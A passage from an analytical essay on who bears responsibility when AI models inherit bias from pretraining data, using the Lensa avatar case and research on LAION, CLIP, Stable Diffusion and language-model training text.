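Trainers can fairly reply that they gave the model away, and few companies would publish free weights if they had to answer for everything strangers built with them. OpenAI also notes that it can't add safeguards or revoke access after release, though it was writing about attackers who might remove a model's safety training. But trainers can still describe their pretraining data before release. The defence is also weaker for a company that keeps some commercial benefit than for a volunteer. Meta, for example, requires the name of any published AI model built with Llama 4 to begin with "Llama", and companies whose products already had more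 than 700 million monthly users must request a separate licence.

A fine-tuner can still learn a good deal about a model's behaviour without seeing the data. *Fairness by Calibration* recommends evaluating each affected group separately, and repeating the evaluation after fine-tuning and after every model update. Finding enough cases is difficult for a small company. If a product makes mistakes for 10% of one group and 15% of another, a tester needs about 680 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large hospital network could probably recruit them, but a two-person company might not be able to, particularly if one group speaks a rare dialect.

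### Choosing the base model

A fine-tuner can be expected to justify its choice of base model even if it had no say in the training data. It can run the same test on several candidates, or count missing documentation against a model. Sometimes the trainer has already published the relevant figures. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 85.9% of questions correctly in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages. OpenAI's o3, whose weights are not public, scored 78.0% in Yoruba. A company that built an advice service for Yoruba speakers on gpt-oss-120b without checking these figures would have overlooked a clear warning and a better-performing alternative, and could not reasonably put all the blame on OpenAI's training data.

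Often the fine-tuner gets no such warning. None of the five model cards gives error rates by race, sex or age. The fine-tuner may also have no better model to choose, since Kim and colleagues found that different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. It can then only test its own product and withhold it if it fails. How much testing is reasonable depends on the stakes. A firm that screens tenants should do far more than a hobbyist who makes cartoon portraits.

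A fine-tuner that skips this work is to blame for choosing carelessly, but that doesn't excuse a trainer that knew about the defect and didn't disclose it.

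## The views that society or the whole chain is responsible

### The Lensa portraits

In late November 2022, Prisma Labs, a company based in Cyprus, added Magic Avatars to its photo-editing app, Lensa. For a few dollars, users could turn 10 to 20 photos of themselves into a batch of portraits showing them as characters such as an astronaut or a fairy princess. Prisma Labs says in its FAQ that it retrained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion on each customer's photos, which took about ten minutes, and deleted the copy once the portraits were finished. Prisma was therefore a fine-tuner. *A.I. is holding a mirror to our society* (Miltner, 2024) reports that people installed the app more than 13.5 million times and spent over $29 million on it in 12 days.

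Many women received sexualised portraits they had not asked for. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist of Asian heritage, counted 16 topless images among her 100, and another 14 showing her in skimpy clothes and sexualised poses. A colleague with Chinese heritage had similar results, while a white colleague got far fewer such images. For *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm*, O'Brien (2022) interviewed a technology executive who uploaded only clothed photos but got topless portraits back, and a Black doctoral student whose portraits often looked like white women. People with bad results had more reason to publish them, so these accounts can't show how common the problem was.

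Prisma raised the question of why women tended to get an "overly sexualised look", as Mishcon de Reya's *Misogynistic data sets and Magic Avatars* (2022) records, and answered it in an FAQ passage that it has since removed. O'Brien quotes the company as writing that the model had learned from "unfiltered internet content" and so reflected the biases people put into their pictures. Guinness, in *The good and the bad of Lensa’s AI portraits*, quotes a further claim that "occasional sexualization" affected all genders in different ways. Andrey Usoltsev, Prisma's chief executive, told O'Brien that neither his company nor Stability AI "could consciously apply any representation biases". The company gave the website Polygon the same explanation and added that "AI is holding a mirror to our society", according to the site's *Lensa’s viral AI art creations were bound to hypersexualize users* (2022).

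Prisma also pointed to its customers. A spokesperson told O'Brien that the results depended heavily on the quality of the photos. When a researcher reported that the app had sexualised pictures of her as a child, Prisma replied that she had broken its terms of use, which allow only photos of adults.

On 13 December Prisma adjusted the model to make nude portraits less likely and added a second step that blurs any nudity that still appears. Polygon's reporter, who is Taiwanese and white, ordered 100 portraits that day. None was nude, but some looked like white women, and Lensa gave her blue eyes although hers are brown.

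### The mirror argument

Prisma's explanation has a good deal of truth in it. Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, which contains billions of captioned web images, including a lot of pornography and many stereotypes. Artists, photographers and advertisers had made those pictures long before either company existed. Northeastern University's *The AI portrait app Lensa has gone viral* quotes a researcher who thinks the portraits reflect worse on the art styles in the training data than on the technology, because fantasy art often sexualises women. Heikkilä adds that other companies built their image generators from similar data. If Prisma had closed down, its customers might have had much the same experience with a rival, and the original pictures would still be on the web for the next model to learn from.

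The comparison with a mirror is less convincing. A mirror would have shown Heikkilä in the clothes she was wearing, not nude. The web contains far more naked women than people see in daily life, and several organisations decided which parts of it the model would learn from and what customers would see. When Heikkilä told the app she was male, she still got some female nudes, but also portraits in neutral poses and a white coat. The change might come from Prisma writing different instructions for men and women, or from what Stable Diffusion associates with each sex. In a follow-up article for MIT Technology Review (2022), she argued that somebody had consciously chosen the colour schemes, the scenes and the body parts to highlight. Prisma did choose the themes, but the emphasis on certain body parts could have come from the base model.

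The companies could still be responsible even if every bias in the portraits came from society. Usoltsev denies only that they meant to produce biased portraits. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that the law classes harmful actions as reckless or negligent as well as intentional. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message can be at fault without having meant to hit anyone.

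There are good grounds for calling Prisma negligent. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, it acknowledged that the model might reproduce "some societal biases" and produce unsafe content. LAION, the group that compiled the training images, described them as uncurated and warned against using them in finished products. In September, two months before Prisma launched its feature, Heikkilä had reported that searching the data for "Asian" brought up almost nothing but pornography.

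Stability AI told Heikkilä that it had released the original model with a safety filter, which would have removed these images but which Lensa did not appear to have used. Prisma could also have found the problem with a small test. If 16% of the portraits of a customer like Heikkilä were topless, and each portrait were independent, a batch of 20 would include at least one topless portrait about 97% of the time (1 − 0.84²⁰). Even at a tenth of that rate, 300 test portraits would include one 99% of the time.

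Stability AI's defence has a different weakness, which is that the company chose how much to filter its training data. Prisma called the data "unfiltered", but Stability AI had removed illegal material from it. OpenAI went further with its own image generator, DALL-E 2, and removed graphic sexual and violent pictures, but as a side effect the model drew fewer women. A careful company might reasonably have hesitated over how to filter the data, but it could not reasonably say that it had no choice. As Ryan Steed, who studies bias in image generators, told Heikkilä, someone has to choose the data, decide to build the model and decide whether to reduce its biases.

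Even so, a customer might not have won in court. Cooper and colleagues list discrimination by automated systems among the harms that the law does not yet fully recognise, so a company can be at fault for a demeaning portrait without owing anyone compensation.

Much of the press nevertheless accepted the mirror argument. Miltner analysed 135 English-language articles about Lensa, 63 of which discussed biased content, and found that they blamed Stable Diffusion and its data almost exclusively. She argues that this coverage made the harm look inevitable, which benefits the companies that profit from the technology. Her study covers only what journalists wrote, so it can't show what readers came to believe. But Prisma's conduct supports her point, since it introduced its safeguards against nudity eight days after the first critical articles in her sample.

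### Society's share

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a more useful account of society's responsibility in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006). Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt intends no harm and usually breaks no rule, but millions of such purchases, along with the decisions of retailers and factory owners, keep the system going.

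Under what Young called the liability model, people respond to such cases by looking for a wrongdoer whose past actions caused the harm, and in blaming that person they usually clear everyone else. Under her social connection model, everyone who contributes to an unjust system through ordinary, accepted behaviour shares a responsibility to help change it. This responsibility concerns the future and carries no blame, and people can meet it only by acting together. How much each person should do depends on their power over the system, how much they benefit from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise with others. Victims share the responsibility too, because they have the strongest interest in change.

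On this account, an illustrator who draws scantily clad warriors is not to blame for Heikkilä's portraits but has some reason to support better practice. The women who published their results were already doing what Young recommends. Prisma could still be to blame, however. Young kept the liability model for people who do identifiable wrong, so society's share of responsibility does not reduce a negligent company's share.

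The weak point in Young's model is that it excludes blame. In a foreword to Young's posthumous book on the subject, Martha Nussbaum objected that a person who keeps neglecting a responsibility must at some point be to blame. That seems right, particularly for a company. Prisma may have had an excuse in November 2022, but it could not have claimed surprise if it had still been selling the same portraits a year later.

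### The problem of many hands

If several companies contributed to a harm, it can be hard to say what any one of them did wrong. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson proposed judging individuals by whether they helped cause the result and did so willingly, and rejected the usual solutions of blaming whoever was in charge or the organisation as a whole.

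Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, suggests two ways to make the problem more manageable. The first is to describe the failure narrowly. After an oil spill, it is quite possible to name the people who skipped the usual safety precautions at the well, even though it may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage. Similarly, Prisma knows who decided whether to switch on a safety filter, even though nobody can say who caused the sexualisation of women in art. The second is to be strict about accepting ignorance as an excuse. Some kinds of mistake are so common that any competent official should expect them, even without knowing who will make them or when. Prisma did not need to foresee Heikkilä's portraits in particular to expect that a model trained on raw web images would depict some customers undressed.

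Thompson concedes that the harm may still exceed what the individuals involved can fairly be blamed for. The remedy is to appoint someone in advance to oversee the whole arrangement and answer for it if it fails again. A government can create such a post for its own departments. Separate companies have no common superior who could do this, so they would have to agree on an overseer by contract or accept one from a regulator.

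In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software, which teams and organisations produce together, often using components written elsewhere. She identified three more barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and owning software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers. The mirror argument relies on at least one of them, since it treats a biased result as something no developer could have prevented.

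The structure of the AI industry makes matters worse because each company sees only part of its supply chain. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of a company's view the "accountability horizon" and place it one or two steps away. So often no company can assess the risks properly, because none knows enough about both how a model was made and how it is used.

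Cobbe and colleagues mainly discuss models that companies keep on their own servers and rent out. Prisma could see more than most of the customers they describe, because it had its own copy of Stable Diffusion and LAION had made its dataset public. It could have searched the training images, as journalists and researchers did. Stability AI, however, had no practical way to monitor what people did with the copies of the model they downloaded.

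### How developers see their own part

Developers who see a problem further along the chain may not feel obliged to act on it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; journal version 2023), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems, recruited through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals. The interviewees, all but one of them men, included employees of eight companies, researchers at three universities and contributors to six open-source projects.

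The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought preventing it was someone else's job. Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. One developer near the start of the chain compared his work to making equipment that makes pipes, which someone else then turns into gun barrels. An engineer in the middle, who assembled machine-translation demos, knew that translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to know this too and believed the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. Further down, a technical lead who built virtual-reality software for the defence industry was relieved that other staff dealt with its users.

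The translation engineer also said that his data "was taken" from official sources. This was one of several cases in which interviewees used the passive voice to describe decisions they could have made differently. Thompson criticises the same habit in the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which states that "information was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it.

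Interviews with 27 volunteers can't show how widespread these attitudes are, and they record what people said about their work, not how their products turned out. But they suggest why a fault known to everyone in a chain can still reach the public. Some interviewees had also acted against harm when they could see it. One team removed parts of a face-detection tool to make it harder to turn into a facial-recognition system. Another interviewee, a developer, had watched a client's videos of garment workers on 15-hour shifts. She said her team gave low priority to a project to track the workers until the client withdrew.

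Widder and Nafus suggest that each company could add to a model's documentation as the model changes hands, and that customers could question their suppliers about training data, as buyers of physical goods already do. This might be difficult in practice because their interviewees often saw model cards as tedious paperwork and passed them to contractors, who would have known even less about the model's history.

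### When shared responsibility becomes nobody's

Sharing responsibility can make it easier to avoid. Thompson argues that if everyone is responsible, probably no one will do anything. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine kinds of condition that defeat accountability for AI, including the spread of responsibility across organisations and the difficulty of tracing a result to its cause.

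Suppose a fault will cause $1 million of harm, and any one of five companies could prevent it for $300,000. If all five must split the compensation equally, each would save only $200,000 by preventing the fault, so none has a financial reason to do it. Yet prevention would leave the five companies $700,000 better off in total.

One solution is to hold a single party strictly liable, so that it pays regardless of fault. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the problem of many hands has already prompted arguments for this approach. Strict liability prevents harm only if the party that pays can also fix the defect.

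A better solution is to divide responsibility unequally. Cobbe and colleagues argue that some companies in a chain only provide supporting services and are not responsible for the result, that the others contribute to different degrees, and that no company is responsible for the whole. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Young would also consider how much each party benefits. In the example of the five companies, charging the full $1 million to the one that controls the faulty component would give it ample reason to spend $300,000.

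Control matters most in deciding who must make a repair, because ordering a party to do something it can't do is pointless. Knowledge matters most in deciding who is to blame. Benefit is a reason for a company to contribute to the cost of a repair even if it did nothing wrong. No formula combines these criteria into a percentage, but blame does not have to add up to 100%. If two nurses both skip the same safety check, one's carelessness does not reduce the other's blame.

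### Dividing responsibility for Lensa

LAION controlled which images entered the dataset and knew they were uncurated. In its favour, it disclosed this, advised against commercial use and let outsiders inspect the data. It had a duty to describe the contents accurately and to make explicit images easier to exclude, and it later introduced filters for them.

Stability AI chose to train on that data and decided how much of it to remove, so it bears the main responsibility for the associations that Stable Diffusion learned, which could affect every app built on the model. It warned of biases and supplied a filter, but it could not make Prisma use the filter after release. That is a good defence against a complaint about the nude portraits, but a poor answer to the student whose portraits made her look white, because a nudity filter does nothing about skin colour.

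Prisma has the largest share of responsibility for the nude portraits. It chose the base model and the themes, received the customers' money, and could have tested the results on its own staff or stopped selling the feature at any time. It had less control over the whitened faces, because ten minutes of training on a customer's photos evidently did not always overcome what the model had already learned, and Prisma could not rewrite the original dataset. But it could have tested the app on people with different skin colours, warned customers about the results or chosen another model.

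Customers chose the photos, but someone who uploads ordinary selfies has no control over whether the app removes her clothes. It is different when a user deliberately misuses the app. Guinness describes how TechCrunch journalists uploaded a set of genuine photos along with five doctored ones of an actor's face on a topless body, and got 11 topless portraits out of 100. A person who did that to harass someone would be to blame, although Prisma would still have to explain why its app made it so easy.

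Amazon, whose servers held the images and the model, provided the kind of supporting service that Cobbe and colleagues would leave out. Prisma could have rented servers from another company and produced the same portraits. The people whose pictures filled the dataset affected the result collectively, but no single artist could have changed what the model learned by taking a picture down. They have the kind of responsibility Young described, to help change a culture that sexualises women, but Prisma could switch on a filter without waiting for them to do so.

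## How much of the bias comes from the training data

Most arguments about who is responsible for an inherited bias assume that it came from the pretraining data. Outsiders can check this only when the data are public, so much of the evidence on images comes from the datasets of LAION, a German non-profit. For text, a few developers have published both a language model and its training data.

### From web pages to a biased model

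Bias can start with who appears in the training images. LAION-400M, released in 2021, pairs about 400 million web images with their captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people in those images and found that about 42% were men and 35% women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next-largest group. For more than half the people, there was no clear visual clue to their race.

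The captions add their own skew, because people tend to mention what surprises them. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that captions in a larger LAION dataset stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.

A caption describes the whole picture, so its words occur together with whichever groups the picture shows. Only about 17% of the pictures with people in them show both men and women, so a word such as "engineer" usually appears with only one sex.

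A model learns pairings such as "engineer" with men because they help it with its training task. CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers. Training moves an image's list closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. If most pictures captioned "engineer" show men, moving "engineer" closer to pictures of men reduces the model's average error. The training objective doesn't distinguish what engineers do from who happened to be photographed doing it. A language model learns the same kind of pairing by predicting the next word. Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to process prompts, so it can acquire biases from CLIP's training data, which OpenAI has never published, in addition to those from LAION's data.

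### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Earlier audits had labelled only parts of LAION's datasets. Girrbach and colleagues started from the 375.7 million images they could still download in September 2022. LAION distributes web addresses, and some of the linked pictures disappear. A detector drew a box around each person it found, 276.8 million in all. The researchers discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, which were too small to label reliably, leaving 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

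For gender, three AI models labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had labelled alike, and used most of them to train a classifier that then labelled the whole dataset. The classifier gave the agreed label for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. A race classifier built in a similar way, with seven groups and an "unclear" category, gave the agreed label 87.4% of the time.

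Two people also labelled 648 of the images, which is a useful check because AI models can agree by making the same mistake. They never contradicted the classifier about whether someone was male or female, although it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where they chose "unclear". Perceived race was much less certain. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.638 against the two people, who scored only 0.654 against each other. The classifier is therefore about as reliable as a second person, but its labels describe how someone looks to an observer, and observers often disagree.

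Girrbach and colleagues then retrieved every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared in these images 57% more often than expected from their share of the whole dataset, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women.

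When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured may be a victim, a police officer or a politician giving a speech rather than a criminal. CLIP still learns to pair the image with the word. The figure for Middle Eastern people could also be too high if the race classifier relied partly on surroundings, such as soldiers or rubble.

### How well the data predict the model

To test whether such pairings reach the models, the researchers took words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from two published lists. They kept the words that appear at least 100 times in LAION-400M, 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other. For each word, they found the images with captions containing it and kept those that showed only women or only men. They measured bias in the data as the share of these images that showed women.

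For CLIP, they measured whether each word c lies closer to pictures of women or of men:

d(c) = [mean similarity of c to pictures of women − mean similarity of c to pictures of men] ÷ standard deviation of c's similarity to all the pictures.

A positive d means CLIP associates the word with women. For Stable Diffusion, they generated pictures of each category, aiming for 100 that each showed one person of clear gender, and calculated the share of women.

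They then plotted the bias in the data against the bias in the model, with one point for each word, and fitted a straight line. For CLIP, using the longer word list, the line accounted for 57%, 64% or 71% of the variation between words, depending on which of three sets of images they used to test the model, with the highest figure coming from LAION's own images. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it accounted for 64% and 63%. The shorter list gave weaker results, probably because it has more adjectives and other general words that often have nothing to do with people. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that direct co-occurrence in the data predicts 60 to 70% of the models' gender bias.

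That percentage measures how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men, but it is a poor guide to the size of the lean. Suppose women appear in 30% of a dataset's pictures of pilots, 50% of those of clerks and 70% of those of nurses, and a model draws women 10%, 50% and 90% of the time. The three points lie on a straight line, so the data predict 100% of the variation, but the model is far more skewed than its data.

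Several things could account for the other 30 to 40%. A word can pick up a bias indirectly: if "quarterback" mostly appears with men, and "touchdown" mostly appears with "quarterback", a model may link "touchdown" with men even if few "touchdown" pictures show anyone clearly. The relationship may be nonlinear, although allowing for that raised the explained share by only one to three percentage points. The training method may matter too, but testing that would require retraining CLIP from scratch. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, particularly for Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a different LAION dataset from the one the researchers labelled. Because indirect associations also come from the data, the unexplained share does not measure how much bias the trainer's methods added.

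The result covers only gender, which the classifier treated as binary. The regression was inconclusive for race because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

### Bias amplification

When training data favour a group, bias amplification is that group's share of the model's outputs minus its share of the data. Suppose 80% of the training pictures of engineers show men, and 92% of the model's pictures of engineers do. The amplification is 12 percentage points.

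Seshadri and colleagues used a version that works for jobs dominated by either sex:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage in the training images. In the invented example, G is 8 and T is 20, so A = |8 − 50| − |20 − 50| = 42 − 30 = 12.

"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" tested Stable Diffusion on 62 occupations. For each occupation, it generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared their gender ratios with those of 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. The average amplification was 12.57 percentage points, so the model seemed to make the gender bias in its data considerably worse.

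Most of the apparent amplification of bias came from how the training images were compared with the model's output. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did, and captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% of those the model generated. Among training images whose captions did not mention gender, women also made up 10% of the engineers.

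The figures for mechanics show how this happens. Suppose 20 of 100 pictured mechanics are women. If captions mention gender for 68% of the women and 30% of the men, about 6 women and 56 men have captions that don't mention it. A model that matched the gender split in those 62 pictures would draw women about 10% of the time, and would appear to have halved their 20% share.

Leaving out captions with gender words cut the average amplification to 8.66 points. Choosing captions worded like the prompts cut it to 6.76, and doing both cut it to 4.35. With the captions themselves as prompts, it fell to 0.68, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. That test favors the model, since few people write prompts that way and many captions reveal the person's gender. Some amplification remained in the more realistic tests. Even with both corrections, the prompt "A portrait photo of" produced 8.72 points,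 for reasons the researchers could not identify.

This changes the likely remedy, though it doesn't help a customer who asks for a picture of an engineer and gets a man nine times out of ten. If the model is mostly copying the pictures whose captions resemble the request, the pictures and captions need more attention than the training algorithm. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type, which is a job for whoever prepares the pretraining data.

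### Whether larger datasets are more biased

A larger training dataset may contain a higher share of hateful text, although developers often hope that size will dilute a dataset's faults. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion images with English captions. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and used software to flag hateful, targeted or aggressive text. The share of captions flagged was nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, found that filtering out unsafe images still leaves some hateful captions.

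The 12% is a relative increase on a small number. According to *Research shows that training on larger datasets can increase social bias*, a summary of the work for a general audience, the share of captions scored as hateful rose by at most about 0.1 percentage points. The software also scores some captions wrongly. For example, it scored as aggressive a plea for anyone who knew the man in the picture to tell him to burn his trousers. Such errors probably affect both datasets, though, so they do not explain the difference.

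The same group then tested 14 versions of CLIP on standardised photographs of 597 people, all in the same grey T-shirt (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, 2024). Each model had to match every face to one of eight labels, which were "human being" and seven offensive ones, including "criminal" and "gorilla". The table shows how often three designs labelled men "criminal" after training on each dataset. ViT-L-14 is nearly three times the size of the other two.

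| Design | Black men, 400 million images | Black men, 2 billion images | White men, 400 million images | White men, 2 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0% | 49.5% | 62.6% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5% | 79.6% | 89.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4% | 77.4% | 8.1% | 61.3% |

More data made the largest model much worse and the two smaller ones better. But the gap between Black and White men grew both in the largest model, from 4 to 16 percentage points, and in ViT-B-32, from 10 to 46 points, even though ViT-B-32 had improved for both groups.

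Birhane and colleagues present the results as evidence that larger datasets make racial stereotypes worse, but the smaller models' results are hard to reconcile with that claim. They also warn that the results are brittle and that replacing "human being" with a synonym could reverse them. Still, their test shows that a developer can't rely on more data to remove a stereotype.

Later work mostly suggests that the contents of a dataset matter more than its size. A 2025 audit by Al Sahili and colleagues, cited by Girrbach and colleagues, also found more gender and racial skew in models trained on the larger LAION dataset. But *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets, measuring how strongly each model associated groups of people with pleasant or unpleasant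 things. The choice of dataset predicted the bias best, while dataset size, model size and model design had no significant effect. Datasets that developers had filtered for quality tended to produce more bias. An earlier comparison of only nine models had found that larger datasets reduced bias.

Some of the disagreement may come from grouping different kinds of bias together. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that training on 100 billion examples narrowed differences in error rates between groups but had no effect on skewed representation or stereotyped associations. This makes sense because a model that has seen few pictures of a group will recognise that group better after seeing more, whereas more pictures from the same web repeat the same stereotypes. Similarly, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*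 (2026) found that larger and better-curated datasets made models less likely to rely on misleading cues.

### Tracing text biases to documents

Researchers can trace bias more closely in language models, because some developers publish both the training text and copies of the model saved during training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 such copies on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy".

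They compared the model's preference with how often the words occur together in its pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))].

Suppose "Italy" appears in 10,000 of a million passages and "lazy" in 5,000. By chance, both words would appear together in about 50 passages. If they appear together in 100, twice as many, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is 1, using base-2 logarithms. If "Italy" and "diligent" appear together only as often as chance predicts, their PMI is 0, so "Italy" is more strongly associated with the stereotype "lazy" than with "diligent" in this text.

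Before training, the models' preferences were not positively correlated with the text. After 2,000 training steps, the correlation was positive and statistically significant, and it grew as the models learned to predict ordinary language. In one model, OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found a similar pattern for gender bias in jobs. It compared an earlier OLMo model with its pretraining text and found that the proportions of men and women in each occupation matched closely, although the model mentioned women even less often than the text did.

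Training data does not fully determine a model's biases. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten models trained on the same text with different random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting weights and the order of its data. Overall bias scores varied by about 4 percentage points, but scores for bias about physical appearance varied by 19. That category has few test sentences, so part of the variation may be noise. Even so, two trainers using identical data could produce models with noticeably different biases.

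Political opinions are harder to trace to training data than pairs of words. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled the training documents of three model families. Only about 5% of pretraining documents leaned clearly left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. On eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in the training data at 0.88 on average. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) made a similar comparison using US Supreme Court cases, but it used the closest public substitute for most of its eight models because their exact training text was unavailable.

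Ceron and colleagues say that their result is a correlation and does not show that changing the data would change the model. The pretraining datasets also agreed with one another even more closely, at 0.96, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. The result fits the view that models reflect the web in general, and it can't show that one company's choice of data made the difference.

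An experiment by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), reported in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, gives firmer evidence. They first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then further pretrained Meta's Llama 2 on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

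Waight and colleagues changed the training data themselves, so their experiment shows that the documents caused the shift. The same documents might have less effect if they were mixed into trillions of words from the start of training. But commercial models completed distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that they had trained on similar material. The problem is unlikely to be confined to China, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pretraining datasets.

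### Cause and blame

These findings indicate that pretraining data is a major cause of stereotyped associations. The best evidence comes from studies that changed the data and kept the rest of the training the same or nearly the same. Because the foundation model's developer chooses the data, it is at least partly causally responsible for these associations.

Other parties also influence the training data. LAION's curators used OpenAI's CLIP to decide which images matched their captions well enough to include. They set the minimum score at 0.3 for LAION-400M and lowered it to 0.28 for the later, larger dataset, for reasons that Birhane and colleagues could not establish. OpenAI's model thus helped select the data that other companies' models learned from. In the Chinese case, the government also contributed by controlling what newspapers print, although it builds none of these models.

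The evidence on how much to blame trainers is mixed. Trainers can fairly say that the effects of changing a dataset are hard to predict, and that a change made in good faith might make some biases worse. When Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of text, removing Reddit posts reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but race bias rose on one and fell on the other.

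But a trainer can measure a bias instead of predicting it. Although Stability AI did not have Girrbach and colleagues' labels when it trained Stable Diffusion in 2022, it could have looked at 500 training pictures for a given occupation, as Seshadri and colleagues did. That is enough to estimate the share of women to within about four percentage points. A sample of that size, drawn from pictures whose captions don't mention gender, would have shown that only one in ten of the engineers pictured was a woman.

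## Whether bias survives fine-tuning: classifiers and image generators

A bias in a foundation model can harm a fine-tuner's customers only if it survives fine-tuning. The claim that such biases do survive is called the bias transfer hypothesis, a name from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022). In its strong form, the hypothesis is that stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. A weaker form is only that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm. If the hypothesis is right, fine-tuners have good reason to blame the original trainers, but if fine-tuning overwrites what the model learned earlier, a biased product is mainly the fine-tuner's work.

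The three best-known tests date from 2022 and 2023, and at first sight they contradict one another.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features as a neural network's last layer does. A positive total means "yes". Training corrects the weights one example at a time. For an input x whose right answer is y (1 for yes, 0 for no), the correction is proportional to

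(σ(w·x) − y) x.

Here w is the list of weights, w·x is the total, and σ converts the total into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, the model's error, so each correction is a multiple of x. If a feature is zero in x, its weight stays the same.

Suppose a classifier separates dogs ("yes") from cats using two features. The first measures how doglike the animal looks, and the second is 1 if the picture includes a person and 0 otherwise. People mostly appeared with dogs in the pretraining pictures, so the foundation model's weights are (1, 3). A fine-tuner then trains it on pictures of animals alone. One shows a dog with features (2, 0). The weighted sum is 2, which σ converts to a probability of 0.88, and a correction with a step size of 1 changes the weights to (1.24, 3). The second weight can't change during this fine-tuning because its feature is 0 in every picture.

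After many such pictures the weights might be (4, 3). A cat with features (−0.5, 0) then gets a total of −2, so the model rightly gives only a 12% chance that it is a dog. If the same cat sits on someone's lap, its features are (−0.5, 1), the total is 1, and the model gives a 73% chance that it is a dog. The fine-tuner would not notice this by testing on more pictures of animals on their own. But if the lap picture had been in the fine-tuning data, labelled as a cat, one correction would have cut the second weight from 3 to 2.27.

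The problem gets worse with many features, because fine-tuning on n examples can change the weights in at most n directions. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a linear classifier fine-tuned on 1,000 such pictures keeps its old weights in at least 149,528 directions.

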